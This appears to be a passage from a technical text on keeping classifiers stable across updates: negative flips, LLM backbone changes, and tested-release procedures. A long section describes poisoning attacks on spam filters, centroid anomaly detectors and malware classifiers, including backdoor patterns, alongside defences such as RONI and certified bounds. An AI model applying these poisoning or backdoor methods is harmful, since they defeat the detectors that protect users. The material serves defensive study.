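The first row also shows that flips don't require new data. The two networks had the same design, training images and error rate, but replacing one with the other would still turn 6.4% of verdicts from right to wrong. Which cases a network gets wrong depends partly on its random starting point.

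### What the penalty costs

When an update adds useful data, the penalty can also prevent improvements. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the old network was trained on half the images and the new one on all of them. Ordinary training reduced the error from 28.6% to 23.7%, with 4.0% negative flips. By the formula for forgetting, positive flips must have been 8.9%. The penalty reduced negative flips to 2.9%, but it also reduced positive flips to 6.5%. It therefore prevented losses on 1.1% of the images at the expense of gains on 2.4%.

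The Android results follow the same pattern. On ELSA, adding the penalty to SI cut the share of malware lost at each update from 3.40% to 1.19% but slightly reduced the share caught. On TESSERACT, it cut the share lost at each update by 1.2 percentage points, but the share caught fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. The penalty makes the new version less likely to change the old version's classifications, including those that wrongly labeled malware as harmless.

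Detection dropped more for newer threats. The share of malware caught fell from 70.6% to 62.0% on TESSERACT apps from the current and later periods. The penalty cut the deeper network's losses on ELSA from 7.1% to 3.4%, but it also reduced the share of malware caught from 76.3% to 63.9%. But false alarms also fell, and the linear detectors improved on balance.

Ordinary distillation (LwF) arguably makes a better trade-off than the flip penalty. On TESSERACT, LwF lost 1.87% of malware per update and caught 84.6%, while SI with the flip penalty lost 1.75% and caught 81.2%. The two penalties differ less than their names suggest, because Ghiani and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.5, which gave correct verdicts only 1.5 times the weight of wrong ones.

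Neither method guarantees anything about a particular update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier formulation by Xie and colleagues that sets a hard limit on the negative flip rate, either zero or a chosen constant. To make this practical, they replaced the limit with a distillation term, which penalizes flips but doesn't cap them. Even a limit that held for every training example wouldn't cover new cases.

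Ensembles reduce flips without this loss of accuracy. When Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 networks in both the old and the new version, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 1.7%, and the error also fell. Averaging cancels much of the randomness of individual training runs, but every case has to go through all 16 networks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the networks' weights, which produces a single network, reduces flips as much as averaging their outputs.

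### Keeping old data and choosing new data

For the Android detectors, keeping all the old data worked best, with the fewest losses and the most detections on TESSERACT. But retraining on everything soon becomes impractical for a large antivirus vendor. Ghiani and colleagues cite a testing institute that records about 450,000 new malicious samples a day. A port that labels 50 containers a day, however, collects about 18,000 examples a year and could easily keep them all.

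A vendor can keep a sample of earlier training examples in a replay buffer. A buffer of 200 examples, small compared with the 5,000 new training apps in each ELSA period, helped only a little on its own. With the flip penalty also applied, enlarging the buffer to as many as 1,000 examples cut flips by nearly half with little effect on detection.

An operator can also reduce flips by choosing which new cases to label, an approach called active learning. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) found that adding labelled images raised accuracy on two standard collections, but the negative flip rate fell on the one with 10 classes and rose on the one with 100. In a separate test with 15 classes, the negative flip rate rose when some classes were rare in the training data, as is usually the case in security data.

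Their method finds unlabelled cases on which the last two versions disagree, picks those the new version has probably got wrong, and has people label some of them. In a trial where the researchers already knew all the labels, drawing examples from the actual negative flips (cases that only the new version got wrong) gave some of the highest accuracy. It also caused fewer later flips than drawing from cases that both versions had got wrong.

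A port could apply the idea by having inspectors open some of the containers on which the two versions disagree. Each inspection would show whether the flip was positive or negative. But inspectors would still need to occasionally check containers that both versions clear, since a threat that both miss produces no disagreement.

### One classifier per malware family

All these methods update a single model, so training it on one threat can change its verdicts on another. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, proposed combining separate classifiers for different malware families. According to Baqazi's slides about the paper, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, each classifier can learn to separate its family either from everything else or only from harmless software.

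The choice matters when a new family appears. If every classifier separates its family from everything else, the new family's files become training examples for all of them, and any of them may change. If each classifier compares its family only with harmless software, the operator can train one new classifier and leave the others unchanged.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm if any of its classifiers fires. Every case that already raises an alarm still does so after the operator adds a classifier. The missed alarm rate therefore can't rise and the false alarm rate can't fall, as when the operator lowers an alarm threshold. This meets universal stability's requirement on missed alarms in every run, even if the new classifier learned from wrong labels, but the requirement on false alarms fails as soon as the new classifier flags a harmless file that no other classifier flagged.

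An operator can still keep false alarms within a limit. If each classifier flags at most 0.01% of harmless files, 100 of them together flag at most 1%, even when no two flag the same file. With a limit just above 1%, the operator could add classifiers until there are 100 and still meet practical stability's requirement for false alarms, as long as drift doesn't change the rates.

The guarantee ends when the operator retrains or removes an existing classifier. Malware families change over time, so their classifiers eventually need retraining, and any flips then affect the files that only the retrained classifier had caught. The operator could also keep the classifier's old version, but every retained version adds its own false alarms.

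Baqazi reports that Kantchelian and colleagues also combine the learned detector with a blacklist and a whitelist, which give known files their recorded verdicts. Like the exact-match scanner described earlier, the lists prevent flips on these files as long as the labels are right. A whitelist can also remove a false alarm without losing any other detection. But the lists don't cover modified files. As Ghiani and colleagues point out, new variants of a few Android malware families keep appearing for years, so losing a detection of an old file can mean missing its newer relatives too.

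### When the language model underneath changes

Some classifiers consist of a written instruction to a large language model, and their verdicts can change when the model's provider releases a new version. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, using models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They changed the model but kept the instructions the same, and compared the grades with human ones.

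With the simpler of two sets of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human grades more often than version 3.1, but 5.7% of judgements flipped from right to wrong. The minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash flipped 2.3% from right to wrong. Going from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini flipped 28.0% from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points.

Given the formula for forgetting, the 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct ones. The older model was correct for about 58% of judgements, and losing 28% of those would reduce accuracy by at most 16 points. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that the older one had got right.

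The rate of negative flips also depended on the instructions. With a second set, which has the model answer a list of questions about each passage, the same GPT update had a rate of only 11.5%. But for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the second set raised the rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. An operator therefore can't assume that instructions that kept verdicts stable in one update will do so in the next.

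Going back to the old model may cause more negative flips than the update did, because it turns every positive flip into a negative one. The more an update improved the classifier, the more cases an operator loses by undoing it. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused 6.7% negative flips, and going back would cause 21.8%.

A compromise is to keep both models and use the old one only where the new one has probably made a mistake. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in one coding test. In two other cases they describe, it repaired up to 40% of the negative flips but brought no clear overall gain, because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one had right. The best warning signal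 differed between tasks and updates, and they chose the signals after seeing the results.

### Verdicts that were right by luck

Zero negative flips is too strict an aim because some of a detector's correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Suppose a scanner has no useful information about a group of 1,000 malicious files and raises alarms on a random half of them. A new version has a better feature and catches 80% of the group, regardless of which files the old version caught. It catches 400 files that the old version missed and misses 100 that the old version caught, so the missed alarm rate for the group falls from 50% to 20%.

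The operator could avoid those 100 losses by raising an alarm whenever either version does. But the old version would also have raised alarms on a random half of the harmless files that look similar, and the operator could not drop those false alarms and keep the lucky catches without knowing which alarms were correct.

Sheng and Lu's results suggest that luck explains some flips but not all. They checked whether the old model had low confidence in the answers that flipped. On a multiple-choice test, an answer that flipped had lower confidence than one that survived in 74% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the update. On one of the coding tests, the range was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%. Confidence is an imperfect measure of luck, since a model can be confidently right for a bad reason. Yan and colleagues also found that flipped images tended to be uncertain, but uncertainty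 did not clearly separate them from the rest.

A ban on negative flips is also too strict when harmful and normal cases look identical. If 1% of containers of some type are harmful and the detector stops every container of that type, clearing the type would create one negative flip for every 99 positive ones. Whether the operator wants that change depends on how harmful a miss would be, but the ban would rule it out regardless.

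Many flips bring no benefit, though. The 6.4% flip rate between two equally accurate networks came from random starting points, and ensembles removed most of those flips while lowering the error. Reducing such flips is worthwhile even if they can't all be eliminated.

How far an operator should go to prevent the other flips depends on the threats. Ghiani and colleagues consider protection against flips most useful where the return of an old threat would do serious harm, and less useful where malware quickly becomes obsolete. An operator can require zero flips on the most dangerous known files and enforce this with an exact-match list. For variants of those files, the operator can only set a limit on the flip rate and weigh it against the new threats that a more cautious detector would miss.

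## When an attacker supplies the example

The people a detector is meant to catch can often add to its training data. Spammers send mail to filters that learn from the messages they receive. Malware writers can upload files to the sharing platforms where security companies collect examples. A smuggler can ship legal goods through a port and let the inspectors label them.

Poisoning means supplying training examples to damage the detector that learns from them. Perhaps only one example in a million would do serious harm, but an attacker can look for it and send it on purpose. Universal stability and practical stability both cover such an example, while guarantees about the average training set don't.

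### Two aims

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, distinguish two aims an attacker can have. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants the detector to miss harmful cases. In an availability attack, the attacker wants it to make so many errors, especially false alarms, that it becomes useless and the operator switches it off. An availability attack can also serve the first aim, because harmful cases go undetected once the detector is off.

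Either attack can be broad or narrow. A spammer may want a filter to fail on all mail, while a dishonest company may want only a rival's bid to end up in a customer's spam folder. Barreno and colleagues add that online learning may make poisoning easier, because the attacker can influence each change to the detector, and gradual attacks may be hard to notice.

Spam researchers tested the second aim in 2004. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the share of legitimate messages among those it marked as spam roughly doubled in the first test and more than doubled in the second.

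### One per cent of the mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter useless. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's words to classify the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

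The attacker sends spam that contains many ordinary words. Once the user marks these messages as spam, the filter treats the words as signs of spam, and legitimate mail that contains them starts to look suspicious. Checking the labels would not expose the attack, because the messages really are spam.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a dissertation that extends the study, reports tests with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. After 101 attack messages, the filter misclassified between 18% and 37% of legitimate mail, depending on the word list. In the theoretical worst case, where the attack messages contain every possible word, it misclassified 96%.

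The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, even the shortest word list added 1.8 times as many words as all the original mail contained, and a full English dictionary added seven times as many. Limiting message length would help only partly, since an attacker could spread the words over more messages.

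An attack on a single message needs fewer words. Nelson assumed that the attacker could guess half the words in one legitimate message, such as a bid that follows a known template. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter classified that message as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

Nelson also tested an attack that makes the filter miss spam. The attacker sends messages that look harmless enough for the user to label as legitimate but share technical details, such as header fields, with spam that the attacker will send later. The filter failed to recognise about 10% of that later spam without the attack, and more than 80% when 1% of the training messages were poisoned. Other people's mail was hardly affected, so an operator watching the overall error rates might see nothing wrong.

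These were laboratory tests. Nelson reported that colleagues had received real messages that looked like such attacks, but too few to poison a large commercial filter.

### A centre that moves

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data an attacker needs to mislead a simpler detector. The detector represents each case as a point and takes the average of the training points as its centre. It raises an alarm on any case farther from the centre than a fixed radius *r*. It needs no labels, and every case it accepts as normal becomes a new training point.

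The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful case that lies outside the radius, and so tries to move the centre towards it. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and sees all its data, but can only add cases. Only accepted cases affect the centre, so each of these must lie at most *r* from it. This limits how far each case can move the centre.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new case counts for less than the one before. Starting from *n* training points, *i* attack cases can move the centre by at most

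$$D \le \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right),$$

where *D* is measured in radii. Moving the centre by *D* therefore takes at least $n(e^D-1)$ attack cases, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph and give a new proof.

But a detector that keeps everything also becomes slow to follow legitimate changes. Operators therefore often use a finite window, in which each new case replaces an old one. The number of points stays at *n*, so every attack case can move the centre by *r*/*n*, however many came before. The cost of the attack is then only *nD* cases if the learner discards a point at the current average, and the same on average if it discards points at random. For *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs:

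| Distance to move the centre | Attack cases, all data kept | Attack cases, finite window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The exponential growth in the number of examples an attacker needs protects the detector only against attacks that lie far outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov tested the method on requests to a real web server and on 20 types of attack on such servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, where keeping all the data would have raised the number of examples needed by less than 10%.

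The attacker's effort still grew only in proportion to how far the centre moved when the detector discarded the old point closest to each new one, a rule that preserves variety in the window. In simulations, the attack moved the centre faster when each case had more measurements.

### Limiting the attacker's share

A limit on the attacker's share of the data gives much stronger protection. Suppose that a share ν of new cases comes from the attacker and that the honest cases are still centred on the original centre. An attack case pushes the centre outward by at most 1/*n* radii. An honest case pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, so the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the average displacement satisfies

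$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, which is too little for any of the 20 attacks on the web server. Kloft and Laskov calculated that these attacks required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated one with a predicted requirement of 15.2%, it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

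A busy website might receive too much honest traffic for an attacker to reach such a share, but at a port that labels 50 containers a day, 15% is only seven or eight. The port could limit how many training examples it takes from any one shipper, although a determined smuggler might set up several companies.

The calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting honest cases. As the centre moves, some of them end up outside the radius, where they cause false alarms and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the system restores a safe earlier version and temporarily stops learning. The bound becomes

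$$D \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With ν = 5%, it is 0.058 radii for a false alarm limit of 0.5% and 0.080 radii for a limit of 2.5%. Limiting false alarms therefore also restricts an attacker who is trying to cause misses. To measure the false alarm rate before any damage is done, they suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and checking it before the detector learns from it.

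The limit has to leave room for ordinary variation. In the tests, the detector started with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless interruptions. An attacker could also deliberately push the detector over the limit to stop it from learning, which would leave it exposed to new threats.

### Poisoning a detector and its backup

Some operators use a drift detector to flag cases that look unlike the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on a malware classifier and a drift detector together. In their scenario, analysts examine the 500 most unusual files in a month and block any malware they find. An attacker's file therefore has to look harmless to the classifier and rank outside the top 500. Those 500 files were about 8% of the month's files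 in their Windows collection and 12% in their Android collection.

The attacker in this study knows a tenth of the training data and can't falsify labels. The poisoned files are harmless, but they all carry the same pattern. After retraining, the classifier may treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software and let through malware that carries it, but it should still work normally on files without the pattern. Researchers call this hidden weakness a backdoor.

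Against the Windows classifier alone, 100 poisoned files let through 87% to 100% of the malware with the pattern, depending on how the attacker designed the pattern. The original training set had 22,306 files, so the poisoned files made up less than half a per cent of the data.

However, the same patterns got 96% to 100% of the malware past an unpoisoned classifier. Poisoning mattered more when the attacker could change less of each file. With 50 altered features, 4,000 poisoned files raised the success rate against the Android classifier from about 72% to 87%. Protecting the training data would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

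With the drift detector in place, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the share of malware that got past both systems. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how one type of drift detector works: it compresses each file into a few numbers and must be able to reconstruct the file from them. Space near the centre of the harmless class is limited, so when there are many similar poisoned files, the system learns to place files with the pattern farther out, where they look unusual.

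An operator can't rely on this effect. In one test on the Windows files, the average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network and the same type of pattern, it fell from 0.63 to 0.59. The experiments also assume that every file added in retraining comes from the attacker, a harsher condition than most operators would face.

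Any requirement based on error rates can miss a backdoor. A test on ordinary files may show no increase in either rate after the poisoned update. The missed alarm rate rises later, when the attacker starts sending malware with the pattern, even if the detector has learned nothing since.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

If no new example may make a detector worse, an obvious defence is to test each example and discard those that do. Nelson's dissertation describes a method of this kind called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which builds on a preliminary version in a master's thesis by Udam Saini. It needs an initial set of messages that the operator trusts. For SpamBayes, it worked as follows:

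1. Set aside 25 legitimate messages and 25 spam messages from the trusted set for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw three pairs of small sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. For each new message, train the filter on each training set twice, once with the message and once without it. Compare how many legitimate messages and how many spam messages the two filters get right on the quiz, and average the changes over the three pairs.
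4. Do the same for the calibration messages to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the new message if either average change is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

Like universal stability, RONI measures the two kinds of error separately. Its training sets are small because the effect of one message might be too small to measure among 10,000 others.

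RONI rejected every message from the broad attack on legitimate mail. With 1% of the training messages poisoned, it raised the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from between 5% and 66% to 95% for all the word lists.

Even when there was no attack, the defence wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. The share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share for spam rose from 80% to 87%. RONI therefore made one of the two error rates worse, which it was supposed to prevent.

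Testing each message also requires six rounds of training, or three if the operator reuses the filters trained without that message. This is easy for a filter that counts words but would be impractical for a large neural network that takes days to train.

The quiz is also too small to reveal the changes that matter when harmful cases are rare. Three quizzes of 100 messages contain about 150 legitimate ones. If a port used 150 innocent containers to test an example that raises its false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.9%, it would expect 0.6 false alarms without the example and 1.35 with it, a difference too small to detect reliably. With 10,000 innocent containers, it would expect 40 and 90 false alarms, but each test would take much longer. Missed alarms would be even harder to measure reliably, since the port has only about 100 harmful containers a year.

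### What RONI misses

New examples can make a detector worse together even when none of them would do so alone. Suppose a detector classifies each type of container by majority vote, and it has seen five harmful and three innocent containers of one type. One more innocent container makes the vote five to four, so the detector still raises an alarm. If RONI tests three new innocent containers separately against the same trusted data, it accepts all of them. Together they make the vote five to six, and the detector begins to clear every container of that type.

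Adding each accepted example to the trusted data before testing the next would expose the problem in this case, because the last container would visibly change the verdict. But when each example moves a detector only slightly, as in the attack on the moving centre, every step can look acceptable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes such an attack on a system that monitors network traffic and retrains every week. The attacker added extra traffic and increased the amount each week. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% significantly raised the missed alarm rate within a few weeks. Smaller increases took many weeks but were harder to notice.

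RONI also works poorly when the damage affects only one target, because the quiz is unlikely to contain anything similar. In the attack on a single legitimate message, RONI rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. In the second case, it raised the share of targets that reached the inbox from zero to 21%, so most of the attacks still succeeded. A backdoor would probably get past RONI too, because ordinary quiz files don't carry the attacker's pattern.

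The opposite mistake is to reject an example that the detector needs. Nelson warns that RONI may discard a correctly labelled new kind of spam if it looks more like the legitimate mail in the training set than like earlier spam. Suppose an inspector finds drugs in a container of bananas for the first time. A quiz drawn from past cases contains innocent banana shipments but none with drugs, so it measures the false alarms that the new example adds but not the drug shipments it helps catch. RONI could then reject the example despite its value to the detector.

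An operator can reduce both problems by improving the quiz. Barreno and colleagues suggested a test set with known intrusions, variants of them, and random cases that resemble them. The port could add several variants of the banana shipment to its quiz before deciding whether to learn from the find. But people have to anticipate the variants, and an attacker may choose a target nobody thought of. A person should also look at the examples RONI rejects, since a rejection can mean either an attack or a new threat.

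### Certified limits

RONI is designed to recognise bad examples. Certified defences are built on the assumption that some will get in, and they come with a proven upper limit on the damage those examples can do. The limit applies to every strategy available to the attacker, including those that nobody has tried.

In one simple design, an operator divides the training data among 101 separate detectors, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. The detectors then decide by majority vote. Each poisoned example reaches only one detector, so it can change at most one vote. If 80 of the 101 detectors flag a file, an attacker must add at least 30 poisoned examples to reverse the verdict, even if all of them have wrong labels.

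If the vote is 51 to 50, however, one poisoned example may be enough to change the result. The certificate's protection ranges from strong when the vote is clear to almost none when it is close. Each detector also learns from only about 1% of the data, which may make it less accurate.

Most certified defences assume that the attacker poisons the data once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier certificates for linear models, against wrong labels and against backdoors, all of which make this assumption. But someone who poisons an online learner can watch how it responds and adjust the attack. Bose and colleagues developed what they believe is the first general method for certifying learners against such an attacker.

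In this model, each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε. The attacker knows the detector's entire history and may choose any example from an allowed set, such as all points within a certain distance of the origin. The attacker tries to maximize the detector's long-run average loss.

To bound this average, the method gives every possible state θ of the detector a score λ(θ), which roughly measures how much future damage the attacker has already prepared. It then looks for a number *C* such that, for every state and every example the attacker might choose,

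$$\text{loss}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \le C,$$

where θ′ is the state after the next update. When these inequalities are added up over many updates, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. As long as the scores stay within a fixed range, those two make no difference to the long-run average. The average loss is therefore at most *C*, whatever the attacker does. Any scoring rule gives a valid limit, and a computer can search for one that makes the limit low.

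Bose and colleagues carried out this search for estimating an average and for training a linear classifier. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned. The damage from three types of attack always stayed below the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and regularisation strength, which lowered the limit on the damage but also reduced accuracy on clean data. In tests on ratings of chatbot answers, badly chosen settings left the learner much more vulnerable.

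The method does not yet cover deep neural networks, which Bose and colleagues leave for future work. It also limits only a long-run average, which, like regret, can stay low despite a week of bad failures. Practical stability, however, applies to every version between two checks.

The certified loss does put an upper limit on the average error rate, because the classifiers use hinge loss, which is at least 1 whenever the verdict is wrong. In principle, an operator could compute one certificate for normal cases and another for harmful ones. If the certificate for normal cases showed that the average loss was at most 0.01, the long-run false alarm rate would be at most 1%.

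### Bounded damage and no damage

A certificate can help an operator meet practical stability but not universal stability. The port's false alarm rate is 0.4%, and the limit is 1%. If a certificate shows that poisoning can never raise the rate by more than half a percentage point before the next check, the rate will stay under the limit until then. The increase would still violate universal stability.

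Ruling out all damage requires different assumptions. The closure algorithm is universally stable even if an attacker chooses the cases, provided that every label is correct and the harmful class has the right shape. One wrong label can ruin it. Certified defences can tolerate wrong labels, but they need a limit on how many examples the attacker contributes. Choosing a better algorithm can't guarantee either condition, so the port has to check labels carefully or control who supplies its data.

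Even a small certified increase in the missed alarm rate can be enough for an attacker who chooses which containers it affects. An increase of half a percentage point lets through only one more harmful container every two years on average, but that is enough for a smuggler who sends one container in that time.

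## Testing a new version against the one in service

An operator who can't trust the learner, the labels or the data suppliers can still refuse to install a worse detector. The current version stays in service until a test on separate cases shows that the candidate is better. In the meantime, new examples affect only the candidate, so they can't make the deployed detector worse.

This remedy works with any learner, even a commercial product whose workings the operator can't see. Its weakness is the test, which is sometimes wrong and often needs more labelled cases than the operator has.

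### The tested update

Viering and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. Labelled cases arrive in batches, and the operator handles each batch as follows:

1. Split the batch into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Add the training part to all earlier training data and train a candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the version in service on the held-out cases, which neither has seen.
4. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the candidate if both versions were equally good.
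5. Install the candidate if *p* is at most a chosen limit α. Otherwise keep the version in service.
6. Add the held-out cases to the training data for the next round.

The last step is safe because the next comparison uses a new batch. Every labelled case therefore ends up in the training data, though some are added one round late.

For the fourth step they used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one version judged correctly and the other wrongly. If the versions are equally good, each such case is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With *b* positive flips and *c* negative flips,

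$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)}.$$

Suppose the two versions disagree on ten of 1,000 held-out containers. If the candidate is right about nine of the ten, *p* is 1.1% and the candidate passes at α = 5%. If it is right about seven, *p* is 17% and the old version stays in service, although the candidate made fewer mistakes.

Viering and colleagues tested the procedure with α = 5% on two artificial datasets, designed to produce peaking and dipping, and on images of handwritten digits. The tests on the artificial datasets ran for 150 rounds with 40 held-out cases per round, and the test on digits ran for 40 rounds with 20 per round. The table gives the share of steps at which the detector got worse, followed by its average error over the whole run.

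| Method | Peaking | Dipping | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always install the candidate | 31%, 19.8% | 50%, 49% | 27%, 42% |
| Install if no worse on held-out cases | 23%, 19.5% | 37%, 45% | 12%, 40% |
| Install if *p* ≤ 5% | 0%, 20.8% | 0%, 38% | 0%, 41% |
| Always install, with tuned regularisation | 43%, 14.7% | 50%, 49% | 45%, 35% |

Harmful updates almost disappeared (the zeros are rounded), with little increase in average error. On the dipping data the error fell, because the test kept good early versions that the ordinary learner would have replaced. Comparing the two versions without a p-value helped much less, because 40 cases are too few to show reliably which version is better.

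Tuned regularisation gave the lowest error on two of the datasets, and its error curve on those datasets, averaged over 100 runs, never rose. But individual runs got worse at nearly half of their steps.

These results are far better than the (1 − α)ⁿ guarantee described earlier, which for 150 rounds at α = 5% is only a 0.05% chance of never getting worse. That figure assumes that no candidate is ever better than the version in service and that the test approves a full 5% of them. With ten disagreements, however, at least nine must favour the candidate for it to pass, and equally good candidates pass only 1.1% of the time.

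The same caution can also stop the detector from improving. At α = 5%, a candidate can't pass with fewer than five disagreements, even if all of them favour it, so it must correct at least five of the current version's mistakes. With 40 held-out cases, a current version with a 5% error rate makes that many mistakes in only about 5% of rounds, so even a perfect candidate would usually fail. If the error rate is 1%, a perfect candidate would pass in about one in 20,000 rounds. Viering and colleagues saw the procedure get stuck when the held-out part was small, and suggested enlarging it over time.

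The held-out cases also have to be trustworthy. They come from the same stream as the training data, so an attacker who can poison that data can poison them too. Like RONI, the test would miss most backdoors.

### One guarantee for all sample sizes

Mhammedi's wrapper needs no held-out cases. After each example, it trains the base learner on all *k* examples seen so far and compares the resulting detector with the current one on those same examples. It switches only if the new detector's average loss is lower by more than a gap $\xi_k$.

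A comparison on training data favours the new detector, and the gap compensates for this. The gap is wider when the learner chooses from more possible rules or when the two detectors' losses differ on more cases, and it narrows as data accumulate. Mhammedi made it wide enough to cover chance errors at every sample size at once. With probability 1 − δ, the expected loss therefore never rises after a short initial period (at least about 60 examples for δ = 5%), however many updates follow.

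The method loses some accuracy. The wrapped learner's excess error, meaning its error above the lowest achievable, is at most three times the base learner's, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The method also takes a lot of computing, since it may have to train the base learner once for every example.

Mhammedi left tests of the method's practical performance for later work, but the formula for the gap shows that it would take a long time to replace a good detector. Suppose the port's learner chooses from a million rules and its current detector has an overall error of 0.4%. Even a perfect candidate could not replace that detector until more than 100,000 examples had arrived, which would take about six years at 50 a day.

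Mhammedi claimed that a variant of the wrapper also never gets worse on average, but Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in the proof. The corrected result allows the average loss to rise at example *t* by up to 1/*tᵇ*, where the designer chooses *b*. With *b* = 2, the allowed rise at the thousandth example is one millionth.

### Spreading the risk over many updates

If each update is tested separately, the operator has to choose α according to the number of updates. Suppose a port wants a 95% chance that none of a year's updates makes its detector worse. The last column shows how many disagreements a candidate needs to pass if all of them favour it.

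| Updates per year | α for each test | Disagreements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 12 | 0.43% | 8 |
| 52 | 0.099% | 10 |
| 365 | 0.014% | 13 |

If two disagreements go against the candidate, a daily test requires at least 19 in its favour. The stricter limit doesn't raise the number of disagreements needed by much, since testing 365 times as many updates takes fewer than three times as many disagreements per test. But a day's new data may change the detector so little that 13 disagreements hardly ever occur.

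The table assumes that the operator knows how many updates there will be. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, removed that requirement by making each test stricter than the last. If δ is the total risk that the operator accepts, update number *r* gets the share

$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

These shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of updates. With δ = 5%, the first update gets 3% and the 365th about 0.00002%.

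The method compares each candidate with a fixed limit on its false positive rate, which is close to what practical stability requires for false alarms. To show that this rate is below 1%, the first candidate must raise no alarm on about 350 normal cases, and the 365th must raise none on about 1,520. The required number of cases grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1/$\delta_r$.

Sun and colleagues tested this validation on two AI agents that analyse data, one deciding whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a product feature. A language model proposed ten successive changes to each agent. The permitted rate of false positive decisions was 5%. Without validation, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With validation, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents had 82% and 96% as much power to detect real effects as they would have had with the best choice of valid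 updates.

They could simulate as many test cases as they needed. A port can't simulate its traffic as easily, but it has plenty of normal containers.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of test cases needed depends mostly on how small a rate or change the operator wants to detect. If a detector's false alarm rate is *q*, the chance that it raises no alarm on *n* normal cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, *n* must be about 3/*q*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the level in Axelsson's network example, therefore takes about 300,000 normal cases without an alarm. One alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000. At the port, 300,000 containers is nearly four months of traffic.

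Measuring the effect of one added example is harder still. Suppose the example changes the verdict on 3 cases in 100,000, making two correct and one wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at α = 5%, McNemar's test needs more than 50 cases on which the two versions disagree, which requires nearly two million test cases. At the α used for daily updates, it requires about six million.

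Operators therefore collect many examples before testing a candidate. A batch of 1,000 examples may change the detector enough for the difference to be measurable on a few thousand test cases. The guarantee then applies to each release rather than each example, which is enough for the operator because the detector in service doesn't change between releases.

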